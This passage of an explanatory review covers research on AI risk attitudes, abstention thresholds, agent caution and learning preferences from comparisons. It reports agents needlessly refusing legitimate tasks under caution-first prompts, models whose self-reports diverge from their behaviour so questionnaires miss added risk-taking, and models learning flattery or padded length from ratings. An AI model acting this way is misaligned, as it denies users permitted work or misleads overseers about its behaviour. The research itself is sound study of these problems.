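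Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha had more success with examples in a prompt. They showed each model a real person's first 30 reserve prices and asked it to continue in the same way. The examples reduced the gap between the model's and the person's later prices from about 0.62 to 0.31, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means distributions that don't overlap. This task was probably easier, since a model can continue a series of prices without working out the person's attitude to risk. Wang, Li and Chen's models had to infer a rule from pairs of gambles, and were also much smaller.

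### Saying and doing

A model may describe itself as cautious without acting cautiously. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They used steering vectors because these can make the same change to a model's activations while it fills in a questionnaire and while it plays a game. If the model has a single internal attitude to risk, a vector that changes it should affect both the model's answers and its play.

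Four small models (Ministral 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B) played two games that psychologists use to measure risk-taking in people. In the Columbia Card Task, a player has 32 face-down cards and knows how many are loss cards. Each gain card adds points, while a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon earns money, but the player loses that money if the balloon bursts, which happens at an unknown point. In both games, the model had to choose the number of cards or pumps in advance.

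The researchers measured self-reported risk tolerance with a broad personality questionnaire that doesn't mention risk and a questionnaire about how likely the respondent is to take part in each of 30 risky activities. They scored the personality answers against a profile of risk-takers, who tend to be more outgoing and open to experience than other people, and less anxious, agreeable and conscientious.

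The researchers didn't have the models write out answers. They read the probability that a model gave to each possible answer. For the card game, the score was

score = log P(more than 16 cards) − log P(16 cards or fewer)

so a higher score means more risk-taking. They built steering vectors in nine ways, in four groups. To make the doses comparable, they added each vector v as

h becomes h + ασv

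where σ is how much the model's activations normally vary along v. The effect of a vector is the difference between the scores at α = 1 and α = −1. Since any disturbance of a model's activations can change its answers, they also tested random vectors, and expressed each effect as a multiple of the typical spread (standard deviation) of the random vectors' effects. An effect counted only if it exceeded 3.5 in the intended direction. The table gives the median for each group.

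| Source of the vectors | Example of risk-seeking text | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions (2 methods) | "Flip as many cards as possible" | 6.2 | 6.9 for personality, 33.4 for risky activities |
| The model's own choices (2) | None | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker (3) | "seeks thrills and adventure" | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles (2) | "imaginative, curious" | 0.4 | 8.9 |

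The last two groups both describe a kind of person. Across all combinations of method, model and test, their vectors changed self-report in 31 of 40 cases and behaviour in none of 40. A model with such a vector described itself as more of a risk-taker but did not turn over more cards. Larger doses, up to α = 8, did not change this overall, though at some of them risk-seeking descriptions made Qwen more cautious in the card game.

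By contrast, the vectors from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 cases but had little effect on self-report. To build one, the researchers showed the model 32 versions of the card game, sorted them by how many cards it expected to turn over, and subtracted its average activations on the low half from those on the high half.

The vectors kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers used them in the other game, so they did not represent a general taste for risk. One vector from the card game raised the card score by 0.85. For a model that started with a 20% chance of turning over more than 16 cards, this would raise the chance to 37%. The same vector raised the balloon score by only 0.12, which would raise a 20% chance to 22%. The method may explain this difference. A model should turn over more cards when there are fewer loss cards or larger gains, so the vector may partly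 represent a favourable set of cards.

### Why the task instructions seemed to work

Only the vectors from task instructions changed both behaviour and self-report, in 11 of 16 and 24 of 32 cases. Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that these vectors contained surface cues. An instruction to "flip as many cards as possible" is about large numbers as well as risk, so a vector built from it might simply make the model answer with a larger number.

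To test this, they built 12 further vectors for cues such as task wording, large quantities and answer format. They then removed from each steering vector whatever it shared with the 12. For a single cue vector q of length 1, the calculation is

v becomes v − (v · q)q

where v · q measures how far v points in the direction of q. In a two-number example, if v is (3, 4) and q is (1, 0), then v · q is 3 and the result is (0, 4). After the removal, the task instructions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, and what remained was no longer distinguishable from the effect of a random vector. The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%. The groups that changed self-report kept about two thirds of their effect on it.

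The researchers conclude that no group of vectors changed both self-report and behaviour through a shared attitude to risk. But the figure of 32% may understate what the instructions conveyed. The researchers acknowledge that removing the direction for large quantities may also remove part of the intended behaviour, because taking more risk in both games means choosing a larger number. A game in which the riskier choice was the smaller number would separate risk-taking from choosing large numbers.

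The split also let the researchers control behaviour and self-report independently. When they combined a vector that changed behaviour with one that changed self-report, behaviour and self-report moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make it describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks, and a questionnaire would not reveal the increased risk-taking.

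### The same texts as prompts

Most users can't add vectors to a model, so the paper's results for ordinary prompts matter more to them. Kocielnik and colleagues took the texts behind five of the nine methods and used them as system prompts. (The two methods based on the model's choices have no text to use.) They calculated how much of each prompt's total effect fell on behaviour:

behavioural share = b ÷ (|b| + |s|)

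where b is the change in behaviour and s the change in self-report. A share of 0.5 means that both changed equally. The median was 0.51 for task instructions and 0.15 for descriptions of a person. With a share of 0.15, self-report changes nearly six times as much as behaviour.

Prompts were generally much stronger than the vectors at the standard dose, with a median effect 11 times as large. Prompts never moved behaviour in the wrong direction, while the vectors did in four of 28 comparisons, all on Qwen. So describing a person in a prompt has some influence on a model's behaviour, but much more on its self-descriptions. If this holds for larger models, a florist who wants smaller orders should tell the agent to order fewer roses, because telling it to be a cautious person may mainly change how it talks.

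Zhu, Shah and Parkes found a similar split in larger models. Each model wrote a short plan before it bid. The risk-seeking prompt raised the share of plans with aggressive language from 6% to 66%, but had no detectable effect on the average size of the bidding errors. The split did not appear with the risk-averse prompt, which changed both the plans and the bids.

The card and balloon games each involve a single decision with no real stakes, so the results may not apply to an agent that works through a long task. The balloon results are also less certain than the card results, because the models put only about 4% of their probability on valid answers to the balloon question and the researchers calculated the scores from that share.

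### Vectors from certainty equivalents

In 2025, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths built vectors from a model's own decisions about risk. They used the model's valuations of gambles, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues later used its choices in a game. They gave Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. They asked the model for the most it would pay to play each gamble and treated the answer as its certainty equivalent. They then asked how much each gamble appealed to it and recorded its activations, h, as it processed the question.

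The next step was to find a set of weights w that predicts the certainty equivalent y of each gamble from the activations. The researchers used Lasso regression, which minimises

sum of (y − w · h)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the weights)

The first part penalises wrong predictions. The second pushes most weights to zero, so that only the most useful activations count, and λ controls how strongly. There is one weight for each activation, so the researchers could add the list of weights to the activations as a steering vector.

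The researchers also built a vector from repeated choices. The model chose between two gambles, the winner stayed, and a new random gamble replaced the loser. Over 3,000 rounds, the gambles the model preferred won most often, which gave a score for each kind of gamble. The researchers used these scores in place of the certainty equivalents in the same regression. For comparison, they built a contrastive vector, the ordinary kind, from the difference between words such as "danger" and "gamble" and others such as "safety" and "certainty".

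The first test gave the model four choices between a gamble and a sure amount, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against $3,000 for certain. The contrastive vector had little effect. The model chose the gamble more often when the researchers added either of the other two vectors, and less often when they subtracted it. This agrees with the later finding by Kocielnik and colleagues that vectors derived from a model's choices change its choices, while vectors derived from descriptions mostly don't.

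In the second test, Gemma rated how risky 150 real activities were, from bungee jumping to cheating in an exam. Of the three vectors, the one from repeated choices worked best for steering towards both risk-seeking and risk aversion. The vector from certainty equivalents came second for risk-seeking, while the contrastive vector came second for risk aversion.

The vectors built from gambles thus affected judgments about quite different activities, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues' vectors from choices hardly carried over from one game to another. The two results may be compatible, because judging how dangerous bungee jumping is differs from saying whether one would do it. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths picked the best layer for each vector in each test by its results on that same test, so the reported effects are probably somewhat too large. The best layers for choices were close to the model's output,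 while the best layers for ratings were layer 8 for the vector from repeated choices and layer 28 for the vector from certainty equivalents. Since no single layer was best for both tests, the study doesn't show that one fixed intervention would control choices and ratings equally well.

It is also unclear what these vectors represent. Almost anyone would pay more for a 90% chance of $100 than for a 10% chance, so certainty equivalents depend heavily on how good a gamble is. A vector that predicts them may represent how attractive a gamble is more than a willingness to take risks. Adding it could make all gambles look better, which would also lead the model to accept more of them. The difference between each certainty equivalent and the gamble's average payout would be a better measure of risk attitude.

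### Stated and revealed preferences in people

People show a similar mismatch between what they say about risk and what they do. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large 2017 study by Renato Frey and others, in which people's answers about risk agreed fairly well across questionnaires. Their behaviour in risk-taking games agreed only weakly with those answers and across games. The results for steering vectors are similar, since the vectors from descriptions affected both questionnaires and those from choices worked in only one game.

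But the two studies provide different kinds of evidence. Frey's study compared many people, and two tests can correlate weakly because each measures a person imprecisely. Kocielnik and colleagues changed one model at a time and read its answer probabilities directly, so chance variation in the answers can't explain their result. The two patterns may therefore have different causes.

The human findings still matter for anyone who wants a model to share their tolerance of risk. A florist might describe themselves as careful with money but order far more roses every February than they can expect to sell. An agent that follows the description would order less than one that learns from past orders. The florist first has to decide whether the description or the orders reflect what they want, so more precise wording would not settle which agent is right.

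## How cautious an agent should be before it acts

Before each step, an agent acting for someone must decide whether to go ahead, ask first or skip the step. A threshold can express the agent's caution by setting how sure it must be that an action is right before it acts without asking.

Suppose the florist's agent is tidying the customer list and is 90% sure that two records belong to the same person. It could hide one of them, which the florist can undo in a minute, or delete it for good. If the deletion is a mistake, the florist will need an hour to piece the order history back together. Answering a question from the agent takes the florist half a minute. Acting is better than asking when

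(1 − p) × L < c

where p is the agent's confidence, L is the cost of a mistake and c is the cost of a question. Hiding the record without asking costs 0.1 minutes on average, so the agent should go ahead. Deleting it without asking costs 6 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. It would need to be over 99% sure to delete the record without asking, but only 50% sure to hide it.

An instruction to "be careful" contains none of these numbers. The agent has to estimate how bad a mistake would be, which may depend on facts it doesn't have. If the florist keeps a daily backup, for example, deleting a record is nearly as easy to undo as hiding it.

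### Replacing "careful" with a number

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating the threshold in the prompt. Their proposal concerns factual questions, where a model can either answer or abstain by saying "I don't know". Most benchmarks give no points for a wrong answer and none for abstaining, so a model never loses by guessing. Under the proposed scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the threshold. If the model's answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is

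q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure then gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2. The version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives 3.)

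A numerical threshold removes the ambiguity in "careful", but someone still has to choose it. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies with the problem and the user. For a benchmark, an arbitrary threshold is good enough if the prompt states it. They acknowledge that users rarely give a threshold in real prompts.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

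For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. They used an equivalent scoring rule, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and the threshold t for abstaining. All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

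A plain instruction had a much larger effect on GPT-5-mini. It gave no answer to 63.2% of the questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring, but to only 1.5% when the prompt told it never to abstain.

Two other studies found that models barely responded to stated penalties for wrong answers. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose points for a wrong answer, with penalties ranging from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even though a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found the same pattern with penalties from 0.1 to 100.

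The difference may be because Kalai and colleagues' prompts stated the threshold itself, whereas a model told only the penalty has to work it out. But a small test of theirs suggested that stating penalties worked about as well, so the choice of models and questions may matter more.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were and applied the threshold themselves, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough. This improved every model's score on a very difficult exam. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where abstaining on everything scores 0. The models' confidence reports therefore contained useful information that the models had not used when deciding whether to answer. But all the scores stayed below 0 because the models were still too confident.

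Rewording a prompt can change how often a model abstains from answering. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at confidence thresholds below 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

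### Naming the option to abstain

A model that abstains more isn't necessarily following the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) separated the two by changing the prompt's wording and threshold independently. The main test used 500 factual questions and 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the models' average abstention rates for prompts with a threshold of 0.75 and prompts with none.

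| Wording of the prompt | Abstained |
|---|---|
| Question only | 4% |
| Scoring rule with the threshold | 20% |
| The same rule as point penalties | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
| Rule and a request for a short reply | 9% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| Rule and "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

With the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it lowered abstention by 5.5 points, though the rule requires abstention to rise with the threshold. The models apparently treated the line as a suggestion to abstain, whatever the threshold.

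With the "I abstain" line, the models already abstained on 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, so their abstention rate had little room to rise. But four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the same line, and their rate rose by at most 3.4 points. The first group answered between 7% and 9% of questions at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A policy that used those models' own estimates of whether they were right, corrected against known answers, would have answered 46%, 17% and 4%.

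Moon also tested whether a good estimate of their confidence was all the models lacked. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average response was 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but they hardly used the threshold when deciding whether to give their own answers to ordinary questions.

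### Training a model to use the number

A developer can train the threshold into a model. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate models with different penalties for wrong answers. On difficult mathematics problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstention rose from almost nothing to 34%. Each model has one fixed level of caution, so a user who wants a different level needs a different model. When the researchers trained a single model to adjust to a penalty stated in the prompt, its behaviour changed only weakly with the penalty.

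*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a technical reason why such training fails. A common method has the model answer each question several times, then rescales each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose two answers are right and two are wrong. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, they are 1, 1, −9 and −9. Rescaling turns both sets into 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the model learns nothing from the larger penalty. Only a group that contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserves some of the difference, and such groups were rare.

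He and colleagues stopped dividing by the spread. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, where large penalties would otherwise have dominated the training. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but its accuracy was still below a 90% target. The shortfall was largest on obscure facts and small or absent on easier mathematics.

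Training can also leave a model sensitive to wording. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow thresholds for answering of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at others. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although a lower threshold should have made it answer more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but over 93% when Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words".

### Responding to a stated probability of loss

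These tests all concern factual questions, where a model has to judge its own knowledge. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), the prompt stated the risk, and the models had to decide how much to contribute to avoid it. Six copies of a model started with 40 units each and played ten rounds. In each round, every copy contributed 0, 2 or 4 units towards a shared target of 120 for the whole game. If the total fell short, there was a stated probability that they would all lose whatever they had kept.

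If every player pays an equal share of the target, 20 units, each is certain to keep 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 36 on average when the probability of loss is 10%, but only 4 when it is 90%. For anyone who cares only about the average, paying is therefore poor value at 10% and well worth it at 90%. In an earlier experiment, human groups reached the target in none of their games at 10% and half of them at 90%.

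Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each paid about an equal share whenever the risk was above zero. Grok 4.20 paid much more. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when the risk was zero and the payment protected nothing. Strong risk aversion can't explain that, though it could explain paying the same amount at 10% risk as at 90%, since a loss leaves a player with nothing.

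The original prompt didn't say what the player was trying to achieve, so the models had to infer the goal. When Huynh and colleagues told them that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk but about 20 units at 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly adjusted to the size of the risk, paying an average of 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%. In separate questions under the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy had the higher payoff at each risk level, even though their payments hardly changed. The study ran only ten games per condition and tested one wording of the goal.

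### Cautious wording and needless abstention

People more often ask an agent to put caution first than tell it in numbers how cautious to be. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) measured the effect of such an instruction on three agents. Each of the 51 tasks included an unfounded warning, and the agent should have completed the task anyway. The table shows how often each agent completed a task without the warning but not with it.

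| Agent | Original prompt | Caution-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |

Gemini completed 96% of the ordinary tasks, which contained no warning, under both prompts, so a test on those tasks alone would have missed the change. GPT-5.4's completion rate on ordinary tasks, however, fell from 88% to 71% under the cautious prompt. Each agent attempted each task only once per prompt. The size of the effect also depended on the setting. In 16 publishing tasks, needless abstention rose from 12% to 50% for Gemini and from 25% to 75% for DeepSeek, but stayed at 44% for GPT-5.4.

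Xiao also compared two descriptions of a real restriction, a legal hold on a document, where the agent should have abstained either way. One was an explicit warning and the other only stated the facts. DeepSeek abstained in all seven cases with the warning and in none with the facts alone. GPT-5.4 abstained in 95% of its runs with the warning and 48% with the facts alone. Gemini abstained in three cases with the warning and one with the facts alone.

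This might suggest that agents react to alarming words more than to the risk itself, but the evidence is thin. There were only seven cases, and the difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek. In the publishing tasks, it disappeared for DeepSeek and reversed for Gemini, and no difference was significant. The study doesn't show which wording works better in general, so both are worth testing on the agent being used.

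### What the laboratories' guidance leaves open

According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidance for its models, ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The ranking doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it answers. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, abstaining could score 0.1 or 0.9, so a model that answers when it is 11% sure and one that waits until it is 91% sure can both be consistent with the ranking. OpenAI has since rewritten the Model Spec.

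The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time, and encourages Claude to find ways to keep working, such as making choices that people can easily reverse. It asks for special caution before potentially destructive actions, when a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. The reasoning is the same as in the customer records example, but Claude has to judge which actions are destructive and how sure it must be before acting.

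The florist can settle some of these cases in advance by listing the actions that always need approval, such as deleting a customer record or ordering more than $500 of stock. The agent doesn't have to estimate its own confidence to follow the list, and a program can enforce it by blocking each listed action until the florist approves it. The florist still has to rely on the agent's judgment for any action that isn't on the list.

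## Learning a preference from choices and questions

People who can't write down what makes a reply good can usually pick the better of two, and a preference model can learn from their choices. A chatbot can also ask people questions about what they want, which may draw out more than they would have thought to put in a prompt. Some recent systems also describe in words what they have inferred, so that people can check it.

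### Turning choices into scores

Most preference models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each output a score, r, and predicts how often people will choose A over B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into a probability. Suppose the flower shop's preference model gives one draft reply a score of 2 and another a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that staff will choose the first draft 73% of the time. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 would lead to the same prediction as 2 and 1, because only the difference counts.

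Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If staff pick the draft with the lower score, training raises its score and lowers the other draft's. A neural network computes the scores from the text, so it can also score replies that nobody has compared.

A choice between two drafts gives the model at most one bit of information, because there are only two possible answers, and less if the model could already predict the answer. If the shop wants level six of eight levels of warmth, three comparisons are enough in principle to find it. Staff would prefer level five to four, then six to seven, then six to five, and each answer would halve the number of levels left. But this requires drafts that differ only in warmth and staff who never make a mistake.

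### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. They were interested in behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a robot doing a backflip. Few people could control the robot's joints well enough to demonstrate one, and the researchers saw no clear way to write a formula that rewards it.

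The robot began by trying out movements. A person watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. A preference model learned to predict these judgments, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to earn higher predicted scores. The person then compared clips of the robot's new movements.

DeepMind (2017) reports that the backflip took around 900 pieces of feedback. That is about an hour's work at three to five seconds each, the usual time in the paper's other experiments. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* calls it "900 bits of feedback", which is the most information that 900 choices between two clips could convey.

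Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers. They assumed that people respond at random 10% of the time, which changes the prediction to

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05

The prediction never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in scores, so a single mistaken choice distorts the scores less. To make each comparison more informative, people compared the clips on which several trained preference models disagreed most. Choosing clips this way made the results worse in some tasks.

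The people comparing clips knew the goal was a backflip, and their choices supplied the criteria for a good one, which the word "backflip" leaves out. The preference model must also be able to represent those criteria. *Preference Transformer* (2023) taught a simulated robot to do double backflips from 300 comparisons. A model that scored each moment separately failed because it could not take into account how many times the robot had turned.

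### Choices without reasons

As LaCroix argues, many different reasons can explain the same choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student likes small classes, and nobody would guess that the student likes names that come early in the alphabet. A standard Bradley–Terry model treats both reasons as equally plausible.

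Suppose a viewer picks a film that scores two points higher than the alternative on emotional depth and two points lower on humour. A model that weights depth at 1 and humour at 0 would have given this choice an 88% probability, and so would a model that weights depth at 0 and humour at −1. If one film in the next pair scores two points higher on both qualities, the first model gives it an 88% chance of being picked and the second gives it 12%.

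Irrelevant features can therefore end up in the scores. When OpenAI trained models to summarise posts, the people comparing summaries tended to prefer longer ones. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the models adapted by writing summaries of the maximum length. ChatGPT users similarly seem to have rewarded flattery as well as helpfulness in their ratings.

Combining many people's choices into a single score for each output hides their differences. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) fitted separate Bradley–Terry models for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different language models. On average, a user's ranking of the language models had a correlation of only 0.04 with the ranking for all users. With Elo ratings, a related method from chess, the correlation was 0.43. This large gap suggests that the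 individual rankings are uncertain, so people may disagree less than the 0.04 figure implies.

### Asking people what they want

Asking people questions can reveal reasons that their choices leave unclear. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes and then predicted their judgments about which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept as valid.

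GPT-4 either invented examples for the person to judge (such as an article on fusion cuisine), asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions about the person's interests and the reasons for them. For comparison, other participants wrote a short paragraph describing their preferences. In the article task, two further groups labelled existing articles instead. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of task and method.

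Li and colleagues scored each method by the probability GPT-4 assigned to the person's real answers on new cases. The interviews were often more informative than the paragraphs or labels, and participants reported that they took less effort. The interviews also raised considerations that people had not anticipated. For example, someone who writes that they enjoy articles about tennis may not notice that this could mean articles about professional tournaments or advice on their own serve, but an interviewer can ask which they mean.

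### Turning a vague word into a measurement

In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) present Attrify, a system for measuring what they call soft attributes, such as how original an essay is. A description is soft if it allows several valid interpretations. Attrify asks the user questions about the description and writes short programs that measure the attribute in a collection of texts.

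In a first test of whether people perceive softness, 62 people interpreted and rated descriptions of school essays, ranging from the specific (has an introduction, a body and a conclusion) to the vague (has well-argued ideas). Across 50 descriptions, those with more distinct interpretations received higher softness ratings, with a correlation of 0.73. Individual raters often disagreed, so the result holds for averages more than for any one person.

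Attrify estimates softness by having a language model write ten ways to measure the description and calculating how much they differ. The result is 1 if all ten are the same and 10 if they are all unrelated. Two unrelated groups of five identical measures would give 2. Attrify then converts this number to a scale from 0 to 100. Its estimates correlated at 0.74 with people's average ratings.

When the estimate is 65 or above, Attrify only asks questions. Below 65, it also proposes programs, describes how each one works and lets the user accept, reject or refine it. Some questions are open-ended and raise aspects the user hasn't mentioned, while others ask the user to choose between interpretations. At 30 or below, Attrify stops asking for clarification and invites the user to suggest another aspect or start a new topic.

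For example, a teacher might say that an essay should "take a clear stance". If this description has a softness of 58, Attrify could propose a program that checks the first paragraph for a thesis statement, then ask whether the writer must hold the same position throughout. A table shows each essay's score on the accepted measures, and a chart groups essays that the measures don't yet distinguish. A timeline shows how soft the description was at each step and which programs came from it.

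In the main study, 32 people each spent 15 minutes with Attrify and 15 with an ordinary chatbot, using a different set of student essays each time. The chatbot could write the same kind of programs and had the same table and chart, but it proposed programs at every step without estimating softness. Participants rated both systems highly, with no statistically significant differences. When asked which they would use again, 12 chose Attrify, 16 chose the chatbot and four had no preference. Of the 28 who chose one, 20 picked the one they had used second.

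Attrify users accepted fewer measures (7.8 on average, against 10.2), and fewer of these were near-duplicates. But answering more questions did not reliably make a description less soft. The estimated softness rose after 46% of answers and fell after 48%. It rose from 39 to 62 when one participant explained that strong reasoning meant empirical evidence, then credible sources, then integration of the findings. Each addition gave the program something else to measure, though a person would probably understand the longer description better.

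Many of the programs were crude. In a later check on 200 essays, 63% of the programs relied on fixed word lists, and 38% scored more than half of the essays zero. Users had still accepted about nine in ten of the measures the two systems proposed. Holter and colleagues did not independently check whether the programs matched what people meant, so the high acceptance rate may only mean the descriptions sounded right. If the flower shop's staff used such a system to define warmth, they would need to test the resulting program on replies they had already judged.

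### Putting the inference back into words

Wojtowicz and colleagues started from people's choices and translated the model's inferences into sentences. Their method first finds dimensions that matter in a domain. For films, a language model looked at pairs and wrote reasons for choosing each film. It condensed these reasons into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and intensity of humour, and described the low and high ends of each.

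The language model then compared pairs of films on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turned these comparisons into scores for every film. An embedding represented each film's description as a list of 4,096 numbers. Finally, the researchers used regression to find the direction in the embedding space that best predicted the scores on each dimension. A preference model could then learn ten weights for a person, one per dimension, instead of 4,096.

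In a test of the method, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. Each person made 20 choices between two options. One of three groups only made choices. The other two also saw three sentences after each choice about what the model had inferred, such as that the person likes highly emotional films. One of these groups could keep or remove each sentence. The other could change each sentence's strength on a five-level scale, from preferring to skip such films to loving them.

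To combine choices and edits, the model looks for the list of weights, θ, that minimises

(misfit to the choices) + (λ ÷ 2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ ÷ 2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

Here θ̄ is the list of weights that the edited sentences imply. The number λ keeps the weights small, and μ controls how much the edits count. If μ is zero, the edits have no effect.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the model predicted a choice that it had not learned from.

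| Information used | Compared with | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices, with ten named dimensions | Choices, with ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Choices and sentences kept or removed | Choices, with the named dimensions | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Choices and sentences changed in strength | Choices, with the named dimensions | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Random directions are an easy standard to beat. A further test compared the named dimensions with the ten directions along which the options varied most. The named dimensions predicted choices better for dilemmas and about equally well for films. Using named dimensions therefore did not reduce accuracy, though it may not have improved it for films.

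Editing improved predictions in three of the four cases, though the benefit shrank as the model saw more choices. In the fourth, where people kept or removed sentences about films, editing did not make the predictions more accurate, but people still clearly preferred the summary of their taste that included their edits. They may favour a summary that repeats sentences they have just approved. The accuracy and preference results are not directly comparable, because the researchers chose the settings behind the accuracy figures afterwards, while people saw summaries based on the original settings.

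The method may suit an assistant's tone less well than films. Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied it to replies from language models and found 15 dimensions, including conciseness, clarity and emotional resonance. These captured only 6% of the variation between replies, compared with about 15% for the ten film dimensions. Much of the remaining variation may be irrelevant to people's preferences, but the researchers did not test the reply dimensions with participants. People can also correct only what the sentences mention, so if staff like replies for a reason that none of the dimensions covers, editing the sentences won't add it.

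### Stated and implied preferences

If a preference is easy to put into words, stating it usually works better than leaving a model to infer it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with PrefEval, a benchmark of 1,000 preferences and matching requests. For example, a user might say they dislike jazz and later ask what to do in New Orleans. A standard answer would include jazz clubs.

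Each preference came in three forms. The user stated it outright, implied it by accepting or rejecting options the assistant offered, or mentioned it while talking about something else. The researchers then inserted unrelated conversation before the request. The table shows how often, on average, six models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, followed the preference after ten turns of conversation.

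| Form of the preference | No reminder | Reminder to consider the user's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 14% | 84% |
| Implied by a choice | 7% | 72% |
| Mentioned in passing | 8% | 65% |

Stating the preference helped, but the reminder helped much more. The models could often infer the preference but didn't use it unless reminded. The advantage of stating it disappeared in long conversations. After 300 turns, Claude 3 Sonnet with a reminder followed 55% of preferences in each of the first two forms.

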